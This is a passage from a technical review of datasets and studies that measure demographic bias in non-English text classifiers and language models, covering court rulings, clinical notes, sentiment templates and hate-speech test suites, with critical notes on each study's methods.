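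Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that their labels reflect judges' interpretation of a particular legal system. Men and women may bring different cases, so different outcomes do not prove discrimination. But a tool that works poorly for one group harms that group whatever the outcomes are, so the researchers still have a reason to measure whether accuracy is equal across groups.

The objection is more serious for some uses of the tool than for others. A lawyer who wants to know a client's chances needs an accurate forecast that includes the effect of any prejudice in court, so past rulings are the right labels. A judge who wants advice on what to decide needs something other than a forecast of what other judges would do, because that forecast may pass on their prejudices.

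Counterfactual pairs avoid part of the problem, because an evaluator does not need to know the right ruling to check whether a legally irrelevant trait changes the prediction. Most later work on court cases uses them.

### Bail decisions in Hindi

*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) tests for religious bias in bail predictions. It uses a random sample of 10,000 cases from more than 900,000 Hindi court documents from Uttar Pradesh, a state in northern India. The courts had granted bail in 36% of the sampled cases.

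They reduced each case to seven features: five keywords from the facts and arguments, and two crime categories. They then trained a decision tree, a simple classifier that works through a series of yes-or-no questions. For cases with a Hindu or Muslim name among the keywords, they swapped the name for one from the other religion and measured how much the predicted probability of denying bail changed:

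| Crime | Average change |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

A change of 0.48 is very large, but the design makes large changes likely. The average case has 345 words and word fragments before processing, and the classifier uses only seven features. A name that is one of the seven has much more influence than it would in the full text. The result is therefore a reason for concern about this classifier but weak evidence about one that uses whole cases.

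The direction of the bias is also uncertain. In murder cases where the classifier had denied bail, changing to another Hindu name reversed the prediction 69 times in total, and changing to a Muslim name reversed it 53 times. Girhepuje and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of Hindus. In dowry cases where the classifier had granted bail, Hindu names reversed the prediction 22 times and Muslim names 13 times. They interpret this as a bias against Hindus, but the result comes from only three cases. Hindu names changed the prediction more often in both directions, which would also happen if the test included more Hindu names.

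The underlying data are more valuable than this first test because they are real Hindi cases with known outcomes, and the names in them roughly indicate religion. An evaluator could use them to test for religious bias in Hindi, which none of the classification datasets in the surveys cover. *InSAaF* (2024), a study of language models in Indian law, identifies region, caste and gender as the other main axes of disparity. It also notes that few legal cases involve tribal and remote caste groups, so even a larger sample might contain too few of them.

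### Language models as judges in Chinese cases

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) created a much larger test for Chinese, JudiFair, in *LLMs on Trial*. The survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale test of judicial fairness in language models. Hu, Xue and colleagues took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and identified 65 characteristics that should not affect the punishment, with 161 possible values in total. They then replaced the sentence stating each characteristic, for example changing a male defendant to a female one, which produced 177,100 versions.

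Besides gender, the characteristics include the defendant's age, ethnicity, education, wealth and sexual orientation; traits of the victim, lawyer and judge; and procedural details such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. Hu and colleagues left out crimes for which a characteristic is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

Hu and colleagues had each model read a case and propose a sentence. The task is regression, not classification, although an evaluator could group the proposed sentences into the bands that FairLex uses.

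*Inconsistency* is the share of judgments for which the sentence changes when one characteristic changes. The paper gives the average as both 15% and 18%. Some of this inconsistency is probably noise, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

*Bias* is a consistent shift in one direction. For each characteristic, Hu and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

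$$\ln(\text{Sentence} + 1) = \gamma + \alpha \cdot \text{Changed} + \beta_{\text{case}} + \varepsilon$$

$\text{Changed}$ is 1 for the altered version and 0 for the reference version. $\beta_{\text{case}}$ is a separate constant for each judgment, so the equation compares only versions of the same case. $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. If $\alpha$ is 0.05, the change makes the sentence about 5% longer.

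*Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's predicted sentences are further from the real ones for some groups than for others. Hu and colleagues use an example to distinguish it from bias. Suppose judges gave men and women 150 months each, and a model proposes 100 months for men and 200 for women. It is off by 50 months for both, so its errors are balanced, and comparing only their average size would not reveal that the model is heavily biased against women.

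At the low-randomness setting, 14 of 15 models showed more significant biases than chance would explain. Each model had 96 comparisons with a significance threshold of 10%, so about ten would look significant by chance, and Hu and colleagues tested whether the actual number was higher. Their test assumes that the comparisons are independent, but all the comparisons use versions of the same judgments, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the published probabilities suggest.

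Where gender made a difference, the models generally treated women more leniently. The models tended to give longer sentences to people with rural household registration, an official status in China that researchers have also linked to harsher sentencing by human judges. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models.

The models that came closest to the prison sentences judges actually gave were also the most biased. This may be partly because matching human judges includes matching their prejudices. But less consistent models also showed fewer significant biases, so randomness may have hidden the biases of the less accurate ones. None of the models was accurate, and on average their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months.

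Most of these models were small or medium-sized, dated from 2025 or earlier, and did not reason step by step, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer models in their sample were fairer.

### Custody under Czech law

Harašta and colleagues tested slightly newer models on a question that a member of the public might ask a chatbot. They described a divorce under Czech law and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. In each version, one parent had a problem, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called either "Adam" and "Eve" or "Parent1" and "Parent2". With nine problems and 20 repetitions, each model answered 720 times.

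The table shows the average percentage of time that each model gave to the parent with the problem:

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but the names are not the only possible reason. Parent2 had taken parental leave and earned less, which may suggest a mother even without a name, and Parent1 always came first in the text. For Llama, the gap was just as large with neutral labels, so the names probably made no difference.

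The large gap for Claude needs checking. When one parent was repeatedly violent towards the children, Claude supposedly gave that parent 8% of the time with them if it was Adam and 67% if it was Eve. The 67% is hard to believe. The script may have recorded Adam's share as Eve's in some answers that listed his first. If so, Eve's true shares for partner violence and for controlling behaviour would be about 32% and 40%, close to the 30% and 38% for Parent2. Harašta and colleagues generally did not keep the full answers in their final data, so this explanation is difficult to check. They call their results preliminary and have not yet tested them for statistical significance.

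The test has no correct answers, and it concerns advice under Czech law, not the classification of Czech court documents. It can serve as a model for building similar tests in new jurisdictions with little work, since a legal expert has to write only one realistic case and a list of changes.

### Court data without group labels

*Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* lists more than 40 legal datasets for particular tasks. Only the descriptions of FairLex and JudiFair mention fairness or bias. The other datasets, which include Burmese cases, Brazilian legal documents in Portuguese and 32,000 German court decisions, would need group labels before they could be used to test fairness.

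Later fairness work on the Swiss cases has not filled this gap. *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) examines how the lower court that first heard a case affects the prediction. This analysis could reveal bias against certain lower courts, but not against women or foreigners.

Privacy is one obstacle to sharing court data. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK built a database to study the country's lay judges, ordinary citizens who decide criminal cases with a professional judge. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the code and results of an analysis of this database, but withheld the data because of European data protection law and Norwegian norms about privacy in criminal cases. Other researchers therefore cannot test a classifier on the same cases.

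### Emergency notes in French

The largest clinical test outside English uses notes from the emergency department of Bordeaux University Hospital. When patients arrive, a nurse writes a short note and assigns a level of urgency. In *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict that level from the note and structured data such as age, sex and heart rate. They used 144,888 visits from 2016 to 2021, half for training and half for testing, and left out conditions that affect only one sex.

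The researchers used the model as a stand-in for the nurses to detect bias in the nurses' decisions. They chose this approach because there is no agreed standard for which level a patient should have received. They had a second language model rewrite each test record with the patient's sex reversed, then compared the predictions for the two versions.

The predicted level changed in 8.4% of pairs. The female version received the less urgent level more often than the more urgent one, by 1.3 percentage points for records of men and 0.8 points for records of women. Guerra-Adames and colleagues add the two figures and report that women are 2.1 points more likely to receive a less urgent level.

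Adding the two gaps seems to be a mistake, because they describe different patients. The gap for all patients is their average, about 1.1 points, which fits the paper's own average difference of 0.011 of an urgency level. With this lower figure, the estimate of how many women in France receive a less urgent level each year because of their gender would fall from about 220,000 to about 115,000.

The evidence that the wording of the notes matters is weaker. The researchers removed the sex field and rewrote only the notes. Predictions shifted by 12.3 points when the patient changed from male to female, and by 10.3 points in the same direction when the patient changed from female to male. Most of the shift must therefore come from the rewriting itself. The average difference between the male and female versions was too small to distinguish from zero. As with the freelancers' profiles, a comparison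 with edits unrelated to gender would help separate the effect of gender from the effect of rewriting.

Outside researchers would need the Bordeaux records to repeat the test, and European and French data protection rules restrict access to them. Guerra-Adames and colleagues repeated the test on English-language records from a Boston hospital and found a gap in the same direction.

### Patients' living conditions and generated cases

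Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, used another type of French hospital text, the part of a patient's record that describes their job, family, housing and habits. They selected 958 of these descriptions, 52% of them about men, and converted them into lists of facts without gendered words, writing "nurse", for example, as *infirmier/infirmière*. They then had nine language models predict each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), with 4 for uncertain.

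The bias score measures how far the guesses are from 4 and is positive if they lean male. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 out of a possible 3, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65. Most models associated manual workers with men, and office and service employees with women. The models also tended to guess that students were female and that smokers and drinkers were male.

A guess other than 4 is not necessarily a mistake, since most builders are men. The test shows which associations a model has learned, but a hospital would not normally ask a model to guess a patient's gender. Ngo and colleagues argue that such associations could still distort a diagnosis, citing an example in which a model suggested menstrual problems for a patient described as male.

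Their source data could support a more direct test, such as whether a classifier that looks for alcohol problems in French notes misses them more often in women than in men. The full set has 1,700 descriptions with labels for 14 characteristics, including gender, income, and ethnicity or country of birth. With so few notes, the test would detect only large differences, especially for smaller ethnic groups.

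Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, studied French clinical cases written by language models. When the prompt did not specify a gender, the models wrote eight times as many heart-attack cases about men as about women. The study measures text generation, but the imbalance could also affect classifiers. A hospital that trained a classifier on such cases to avoid privacy problems would have very few examples of women with heart attacks.

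### Mental health and public administration

There appears to be no text-only fairness dataset for mental health in a language other than English. The closest work is *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction* (2024), which compares data from the United States and China. It tests systems that combine text with sound and video, so its results do not show how a text-only classifier would treat men's and women's writing in Chinese. The two datasets gave different results, but the researchers could not tell whether culture or data collection methods caused the difference.

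The Swiss social-law cases are the closest material in these datasets to public administration. They include disputes over disability insurance and other benefits, and FairLex has 9,727 of them for training. They are a poor substitute for benefit applications because the text comes from a court and covers only people who appealed. Like the other Swiss cases, they have no labels for personal traits.

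## Sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention

A gap between groups measured on real posts or court cases can come from topic, length or style, because texts by or about different groups also differ in these ways. Counterfactual pairs rule out these causes because the two texts differ only in the group they mention.

Most tests with such pairs use templates. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, include this one in German:

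*Das Gespräch mit [person] war [emotion word].*

It means "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]." Filling both slots produces a pair for gender:

| Group | German sentence | English original |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend. | The conversation with him was irritating. |
| Woman | Das Gespräch mit ihr war irritierend. | The conversation with her was irritating. |

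A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive or negative a text is, should give both sentences the same score. As with the court cases, the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer, which saves annotation work in languages with few labelled texts. Small translation errors, such as translating "irritating" as *irritierend* (which is closer to "disconcerting"), also matter less than usual because they appear in both sentences.

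### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The German template comes from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, an English test set on which most of those in other languages are modeled. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote its eleven templates for *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. Seven have a slot for an emotion word, such as "angry" or "horrible", and the other four, such as "I saw [person] in the market", have none. The person slot takes 60 terms: 20 phrases such as "my sister" and "my brother", and 40 first names associated with African American or European American women and men. Each of the seven emotion templates takes 20 emotion words, so the corpus has 60 × (7 × 20 + 4) = 8,640 sentences.

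Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran 219 systems from a 2018 competition on these sentences. Each system predicted the strength of one emotion, or how positive a text was, on a scale from 0 to 1. About three quarters of the emotion systems and 86% of the positivity systems consistently gave higher scores to sentences mentioning one gender. Differences by race were even more common. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names, and more joy for those with European American names.

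The differences were small, averaging at most 0.03, although one pair differed by 0.34. Each system had 1,584 gender comparisons, so even a tiny consistent difference was statistically significant. A shift of 0.03 would change few decisions except for texts close to a cut-off. Most of the systems with no significant difference also predicted emotions in real tweets poorly, much like the hate-speech filters that became fairer by no longer detecting hate speech.

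### Spanish and Arabic versions

Câmara and colleagues had native speakers translate the eleven templates, the phrases and the emotion words. The Spanish version has 8,460 sentences and the Arabic one 8,040, because some English emotion words share a translation. The Spanish sentences contrast Latino with Anglo names, and the Arabic ones Arab with Anglo names. Câmara and colleagues also made English versions of both sets for comparison.

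The Latino and Anglo names come from US birth records for the 1990s. The Spanish test therefore relies on a US social division, although most Spanish speakers live outside the US. In Mexico or Spain, José is an ordinary name and Tyler is unusual. The test can measure how a Spanish classifier treats names typical of US Latinos, but not how it treats a minority in a Spanish-speaking country.

The Arab men's names come from a psychology study of attitudes to Arab Muslims, and the Arab women's names come from a parenting website's list of popular names, which includes Maria, Mila and Lyn. A difference between the results for Arab women and men could therefore partly reflect how distinctively Arab the names are.

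### Measuring gender and ethnicity together

A classifier might treat Arab women in a way that its treatment of Arabs and of women would not predict. To test for this, Câmara and colleagues fitted an equation with an interaction term:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Minority} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{Woman} + \beta_3 \cdot \text{Minority} \cdot \text{Woman}$$

$Y$ is the predicted strength of an emotion. $\text{Minority}$ is 1 if the sentence has a Latino or Arab name, and $\text{Woman}$ is 1 if it mentions a woman. For fear in Arabic, a model called ArabicBERT had the coefficients $\beta_1 = -0.016$, $\beta_2 = -0.004$ and $\beta_3 = 0.018$:

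| Person mentioned | Coefficients that apply | Difference from an Anglo man |
|---|---|---|
| Arab man | $\beta_1$ | −0.016 |
| Anglo woman | $\beta_2$ | −0.004 |
| Arab woman | $\beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3$ | −0.002 |

$\beta_1$ is the effect of an Arab name among men, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of gender among people without an Arab name. Those two effects alone would put Arab women at −0.020. The interaction coefficient, $\beta_3$, is the difference between the actual result and that value.

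How a model scores Arab women, or any other group defined by two attributes, depends on all three coefficients, not only the interaction coefficient. Câmara and colleagues seem to overlook this when they report, based on a negative $\beta_3$, that three English models predicted less anger for Black women. For one of the three, multilingual BERT, the coefficients for anger were 0.014, 0.018 and −0.015, which add up to 0.017, so the model predicted more anger for Black women than for white men, and about as much as for white women.

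The size of the effects is uncertain too. The printed equation treats the coefficients as direct changes in the score, but Câmara and colleagues used beta regression, which normally measures coefficients in log-odds. If they followed that convention, the actual changes in the score are at most a quarter as large as the coefficients, though in the same direction.

### Opposite results in English and Arabic

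Gender effects were the most common. In Arabic, Câmara and colleagues tested five models on four emotions, which gave 20 coefficients each for gender, ethnicity and their interaction. At the 5% level, 15 of the gender coefficients were significant, compared with seven for ethnicity and six for the interaction. Chance alone would produce about one of each type.

The same group could also get opposite results in two languages. These are the coefficients for Arab names in the English and Arabic versions of BERT:

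| Emotion | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.061 | −0.026 |
| Fear | 0.037 | −0.016 |
| Joy | 0.047 | −0.006 (not significant) |
| Sadness | 0.064 | 0.034 |

The Arabic model gives lower anger scores to sentences about Arabs than to sentences about Anglo people, the opposite of what testing only the English model would suggest. This does not necessarily mean that the Arabic model is prejudiced against Anglo people, since Arab names are common in Arabic text and names like Justin rarely appear in Arabic script.

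Some of these models were also bad at their task. Câmara and colleagues did not fine-tune the pretrained models on the emotion data, partly because there was so little of it. Multilingual BERT's predictions of fear in Arabic tweets had a correlation of only 0.11 with the correct scores, so its bias results for that task mean little.

The printed word lists also contain apparent mix-ups. Eight of the ten Spanish phrase pairs are in the wrong columns, with *mi hermano* (my brother) under "female", for example. The Arabic lists give feminine emotion words for masculine sentences and masculine ones for feminine sentences. These errors may be only in the printed tables. If they are also in the test sentences, the Spanish gender coefficients are based on groups that mix male and female phrases, and many of the Arabic sentences are ungrammatical. Anyone reusing the data should check the test sentences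 for these errors.

### Grammar and names

Swapping "he" for "she" changes one word in most English sentences. In Spanish, the adjective can change too, as when *Él se siente enojado* (he feels angry) becomes *Ella se siente enojada*. In Arabic, the verb also changes. The two sentences differ as little as the grammar allows, but if a classifier scores them differently, the evaluator can't tell which changed word caused the difference.

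The results of Câmara and colleagues suggest that the extra changes matter. Two of their five models were simple, one based on word counts and the other on static word embeddings. These two models' eight gender coefficients were all significant in Arabic, ranging from −0.012 to −0.052, but none was significant in the English sentences with Arab and Anglo names. The most likely reason is that Arabic verbs and emotion words have gendered forms, and a model that counts words treats two forms of "angry" as unrelated unless its developer links them.

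A wrong score caused by an adjective ending is still unfair to the woman who wrote the message, but to fix it the developer needs training texts with both forms of the word, rather than texts with fewer stereotypes. An evaluator can separate the effect of the ending from the effect of stereotypes by comparing sentences like *Ella se siente enojada*, in which the adjective also changes with gender, with sentences like the German one above, in which only the pronoun changes.

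Each language needs its own repairs:

- German articles and nouns change with their role in the sentence. "The Jew" is *der Jude* as the subject but *den Juden* as the object, so a template must specify the form.
- Dutch adjectives change with the noun. A program that inserts *jong* (young) before a plural noun makes a mistake, because the correct form is *jonge*.
- Chinese has no such agreement, but "found himself in a situation" sounds unnatural when translated directly. The template in *Bias Beyond English* instead describes what the person experienced.
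- In Spanish, where the subject pronoun is optional, a sentence that begins with *ella* can sound emphatic.
- Bengali has the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so an audit in Bengali must signal gender with names or nouns.

Using names avoids some of these problems but creates others. In the Arabic test, the Anglo name Chip is spelled the same as the word for grey hair. The Arab woman's name Farah means "joy", which is one of the four emotions the models had to predict, so a high joy score for a sentence about Farah may come from the word's meaning rather than from how the model treats women or Arabs. Using ten names for each group reduces the effect of such coincidences but does not remove it.

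### German, Japanese, Chinese and Spanish sentiment tests

For *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues adapted the same English templates to four languages. They tested gender in all four, and race or immigrant status where they found local sources for the groups:

| Language | Gender | Race or immigrant status | How the sentence signals race or immigrant status |
|---|---|---|---|
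| Japanese | 3,340 | 2,004 | Terms for minorities, such as Koreans |
| Chinese | 4,928 | None | — |
| German | 3,200 | 5,236 | Terms for immigrant groups, such as Turks |
| Spanish | 4,240 | 6,360 | First names associated with migrants |

The paper describes these figures as counts of pairs, but they are probably counts of sentences, because the two English figures, 2,880 and 5,760, add up to the 8,640 sentences in the original corpus. The set includes Japanese, which none of the classification datasets compared earlier cover.

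People rarely write "the German man" when they mean a German in Germany, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually leave the majority group unnamed and contrast *dem Türken* (the Turk) with *ihm* (him). This sounds more natural but makes the comparison less controlled, because one sentence has a noun and the other a pronoun. A third sentence with a neutral noun, such as *dem Nachbarn* (the neighbour), would show how much of the difference in model output comes from using a noun instead of a pronoun.

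The Spanish names are based on a study, published in a Chilean journal, of how 40 people with higher education viewed 60 first names. The translator was from Spain, where the same names may have other associations, so they raise the same question as the US birth records. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that the names don't separate migrant status from social class.

Their classifiers rate each sentence from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the bias score is the average difference within pairs:

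$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(s_i^{a}) - R(s_i^{b})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the rating, $s_i^{a}$ is the sentence about a man or the majority group, and $s_i^{b}$ is the matching sentence about a woman or a minority. A positive score means lower ratings for women or minorities. The researchers use 0.12, which is 3% of the four-point range, as a yardstick. A classifier reaches 0.12 if it rates 12 of every 100 sentences about women or minorities one point too low, or if it rates three of every 100 very negative instead of very positive. The second kind of mistake is much worse for the people concerned, so the researchers also counted how often each rating changed to each of the others.

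Classifiers in all four languages showed gender bias, sometimes against men, and those in the three languages with a second test also showed racial or anti-immigrant bias. Bias tended to be lower in English. Classifiers built on pretrained models were less biased than simple word-based ones. The simple German classifier often changed its rating from very positive to very negative when a minority term appeared, while the pretrained one made smaller changes, such as from neutral to negative. But the simple classifiers were also less accurate, with F1 scores of 0.38 to 0.53 on real reviews, compared with 0.56 to 0.65 for the pretrained ones, so some of their large changes may come from a general inability to rate short sentences.

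### Bias from training in another language

A developer without labelled Japanese reviews may rely on cross-lingual transfer from English ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether this imports bias. They used the same sentence pairs and compared three ways of building a classifier:

| Classifier | Text for pretraining | Labelled reviews |
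|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | Target language | Target language |
| Multilingual | Many languages | Target language |
| Cross-lingual transfer | Many languages | English |

Any increase in bias from the first classifier to the second must come from the multilingual model, and any increase from the second to the third must come from the English reviews. Transfer usually made the classifiers more biased, and most of the increase came from the multilingual model. Anti-immigrant bias rose sharply in German because of the multilingual model, but the sharp rise in Spanish came from the English reviews. Racial bias in Japanese, however, hardly changed.

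The researchers had predicted that multilingual pretraining would increase gender bias in languages with little gender agreement and reduce it in languages with a lot. As predicted, the multilingual models showed more gender bias than the monolingual ones in English, Chinese and Japanese, and less in Spanish and German. If each direction were equally likely, all five would match the prediction by chance one time in 32, so this is fair evidence for the pattern. The Spanish and German results also show that transfer does not make every bias worse. Racial bias was more uniform, and on average it did not go against the majority group in any language.

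The study does not show how much of the extra bias is simply extra error. The transferred classifier's published accuracy was measured on US reviews, not on reviews in the target languages. If it was less accurate on Japanese in general, its ratings would also be more erratic on Japanese pairs. It was also trained on about ten times as many reviews as the monolingual classifiers, so the language of the training reviews was not the only difference.

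When the researchers trained the same classifier several times from different random starting points, its accuracy on reviews stayed stable but its bias varied substantially, so they trained five copies and took the majority vote. A developer who tests only one copy may find little bias by chance.

### Multilingual HateCheck

Sentence pairs can also test hate-speech filters, but these tests need correct labels, because a filter that lets every insult through still treats all groups alike. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) contains 36,582 labelled sentences in Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. About 70% are hateful, and the rest are harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote an insult to condemn it. Native speakers adapted the sentences from English ones, mostly as templates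 with a slot for the group.

Each language covers seven groups. Women, gay people and trans people appear in all ten languages, and each language also includes either Muslims or Jews. Other groups depend on the country: lower-caste people in Hindi, indigenous people in Portuguese and Spanish, and Asian people in Polish. Disabled people appear in the seven European languages and Mandarin.

In the earlier count, 41 of the 56 language-dimension cells were empty. Multilingual HateCheck fills at least 28 of them: sexual orientation and religion in all eight languages, disability in at least seven, and race in the five that lacked it. The cells still empty are mainly for age and caste. The coverage is thin because most dimensions have only one group. With the Italian data, an evaluator can compare hate against Muslims with hate against women, but not with hate against Jews or Christians.

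Röttger and colleagues tested a multilingual filter that they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. They published macro-F1 scores by group for the three languages that share the same seven groups, apart from slightly different terms for immigrants:

| Group | French | Italian | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay people | 56.4 | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| Disabled people | 61.2 | 64.4 | 72.6 |
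| Black people | 61.5 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| Trans people | 65.4 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Muslims | 66.2 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Immigrants, refugees or foreigners | 66.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Women | 70.9 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

The score for gay people in French is by far the lowest, possibly because of the word used. The French sentences use *homos*, a colloquial term that can be insulting, and a filter that treats it as an insult would also flag friendly sentences. Repeating the test with *gays* or *homosexuels* would separate the effect of the word from that of the group. French also has the least certain labels. At least two of three annotators disagreed with the official label for 21% of the French sentences, compared with 0.7% of the Italian ones, although Röttger and colleagues attribute most disagreements to careless annotation.

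The filter's larger problem was that it flagged harmless sentences. In Hindi, it flagged 60% of the positive statements about the groups, such as calls for them to take part in government, compared with 19% in Italian.

*HateCheckHIn* (2022) is a separate set for Hindi. It combines 28 kinds of test from the English HateCheck with six new ones that involve more than one language. Every model tested did badly on the six new kinds, and some models were also biased against particular communities.

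### Dutch filters after training on edited posts

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) creates 2,890 sentences by putting each of 85 Dutch group terms into each of 34 short templates, half harmless ("hug [group]") and half toxic ("destroy [group]"). Many of the sentences are ungrammatical because the same templates are used for different word forms, such as *turk* (a Turk) and the adjective *turks* (Turkish).

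They measured how much the label of a hate-speech filter changed when one group replaced another. Zero means no change:

| Dimension | Harmless sentences | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Sexuality | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Religion | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Nationality | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Skin colour | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gender | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The filter was therefore fairly consistent across genders and ages, but whether it allowed a friendly sentence often depended on the sexuality or religion mentioned.

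Bauer and colleagues then trained the filter on real posts in which they had swapped the groups. The average for harmless sentences fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less, but for toxic ones it rose from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. The researchers suspect that unrealistic edits introduced noise. Another possibility is that the new filters classified almost every short sentence as harmless. They would then be consistent on the harmless ones but miss threats against some groups. The filters' accuracy on the toxic templates would distinguish between these explanations.

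### Gender-fair wording in German

*The Lou Dataset* changes the wording instead of the group. Its creators, Waldis and colleagues, took 600 real German texts with masculine forms and rewrote each in six ways. For *Konsumenten* (consumers), the versions are:

| Method | Rewritten form |
|---|---|
| Name both genders | Konsumentinnen und Konsumenten |
| Star | Konsument\*innen |
| Underscore | Konsument\_innen |
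| Colon | Konsument:innen |
| Neutral phrase | konsumierende Zielgruppe |
| New gender-neutral ending | Konsumenterne |

The 3,600 rewritten texts cover seven tasks, including detecting toxic comments and identifying a writer's stance on a political topic. Waldis and colleagues tested 16 models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 from 2024. The rewriting changed 4.6% of the predicted labels on average and up to 10.9% for toxic comments. Models that did better on the original texts also did better on the rewritten ones.

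The changed labels were not always wrong. Versions with a star, colon or underscore tended to improve accuracy slightly, while the neutral phrases and new endings tended to reduce it. The first three versions differ from each other by only one character, yet their effects differed noticeably, which suggests that the models react to unfamiliar spelling at least as much as to gender.

Even careful rewriting is error-prone. Professional proofreaders had to correct 17% of the versions by amateur annotators, and 31% of the versions with a star in social media comments.

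### Language models as classifiers

A chatbot asked to rate a text is being used as a classifier, so sentence pairs can test it in the same way. The Chinese sentencing test and the Japanese résumés described earlier are examples. Newer work has extended the method to traits beyond the usual demographic ones.

*BIPOLAR* (2025) has models rate the sentiment of mirrored sentences about Russia and Ukraine, in English, Russian and Ukrainian. The sentences cover 15 types of event, each with a positive and a negative version. Such pairs, which Garg and colleagues would call asymmetric, are hard to interpret because the two countries are at war and a mirrored sentence may describe something only one of them did. A difference in ratings may therefore reflect what the model learned from the news.

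*Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) uses Llama 3 to rate how positively a sentence portrays its target, in French, English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. With the larger version of the model, the ratings for centre-right and far-right targets differed significantly in all six languages. The difference between the centre-right and the ordinary right was significant in every language except Arabic.

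Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results are out of date. The sentences can still be reused, but the templates in the oldest sets have been public for years, so a 2026 model may have seen them, or papers about them, during training.

Newer models may still fail such tests. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) argues that the usual methods of training chatbots on feedback do not enforce equal treatment when only the demographic information in a prompt changes. For open-ended answers, it proposes requiring the same relevant behaviour rather than the same words. This requirement is easier to check for a classifier because its labels are fixed.

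### Are templates too artificial?

Few people write sentences like "The conversation with my uncle was vexing". The classifiers in the two sentiment studies were trained on product reviews, which are unlike short sentences about conversations. Their results on these sentences may therefore be a poor predictor of how they rate real reviews that mention a Turkish shopkeeper. Results can also depend on how a template is worded. *Bias Beyond English* cites research on this problem and recommends testing several paraphrases of each template.

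Isolating a cause requires controlled sentences, but researchers can create them by editing real texts instead of using templates, as they did for the Chinese judgments and the Lou Dataset. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) applies this approach to 3,000 real call-centre transcripts and 18 language models, but the transcripts are proprietary, so other researchers cannot reuse them.

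Editing real text causes the same problems of grammar and meaning on a larger scale. In Dutch, *iemand zwart maken* (literally "to make someone black") means to discredit someone. A language model that edited posts for Bauer and colleagues treated *zwart* as a skin colour and produced the meaningless *iemand wit maken* ("to make someone white"). A simpler program changed "speak Dutch" to "speak Latina". A native speaker can check eleven templates in an afternoon, but checking 20,000 edited posts would take far longer.

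*From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) tests language models for stereotypes using 12,000 items from Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French and German, with equal numbers for gender, race and religion. The researchers translated their search terms but not the posts, and linked the blanks in each text so that word endings would reveal less about the missing group. The items measure stereotypes rather than a classifier's errors, but a developer could test a hate-speech filter by preparing posts in the same way and adding labels.

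For now, templates are the easiest way to find a bias and its cause in most of these languages. A consistent difference between a classifier's outputs for the two sentences in each pair is good evidence that it reacts to the group term or to the grammatical changes the term requires.

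## Tests of the pretrained model and what they predict about the classifier

Most of the datasets described so far need a working classifier, and many also need texts with correct labels. Many languages have neither. Researchers can still test a pretrained model in these languages with a word list, a few templates or some translated text. A developer who wants to build a classifier on that model needs to know whether the model's bias score predicts the classifier's mistakes.

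### Distances between occupation and gender words

In static word embeddings, words used in similar contexts get similar lists of numbers. Besides the biographies described earlier, *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* introduces a score for the embeddings themselves, called inBias:

$$\text{inBias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|d(m_i, S_M) - d(f_i, S_F)\right|$$

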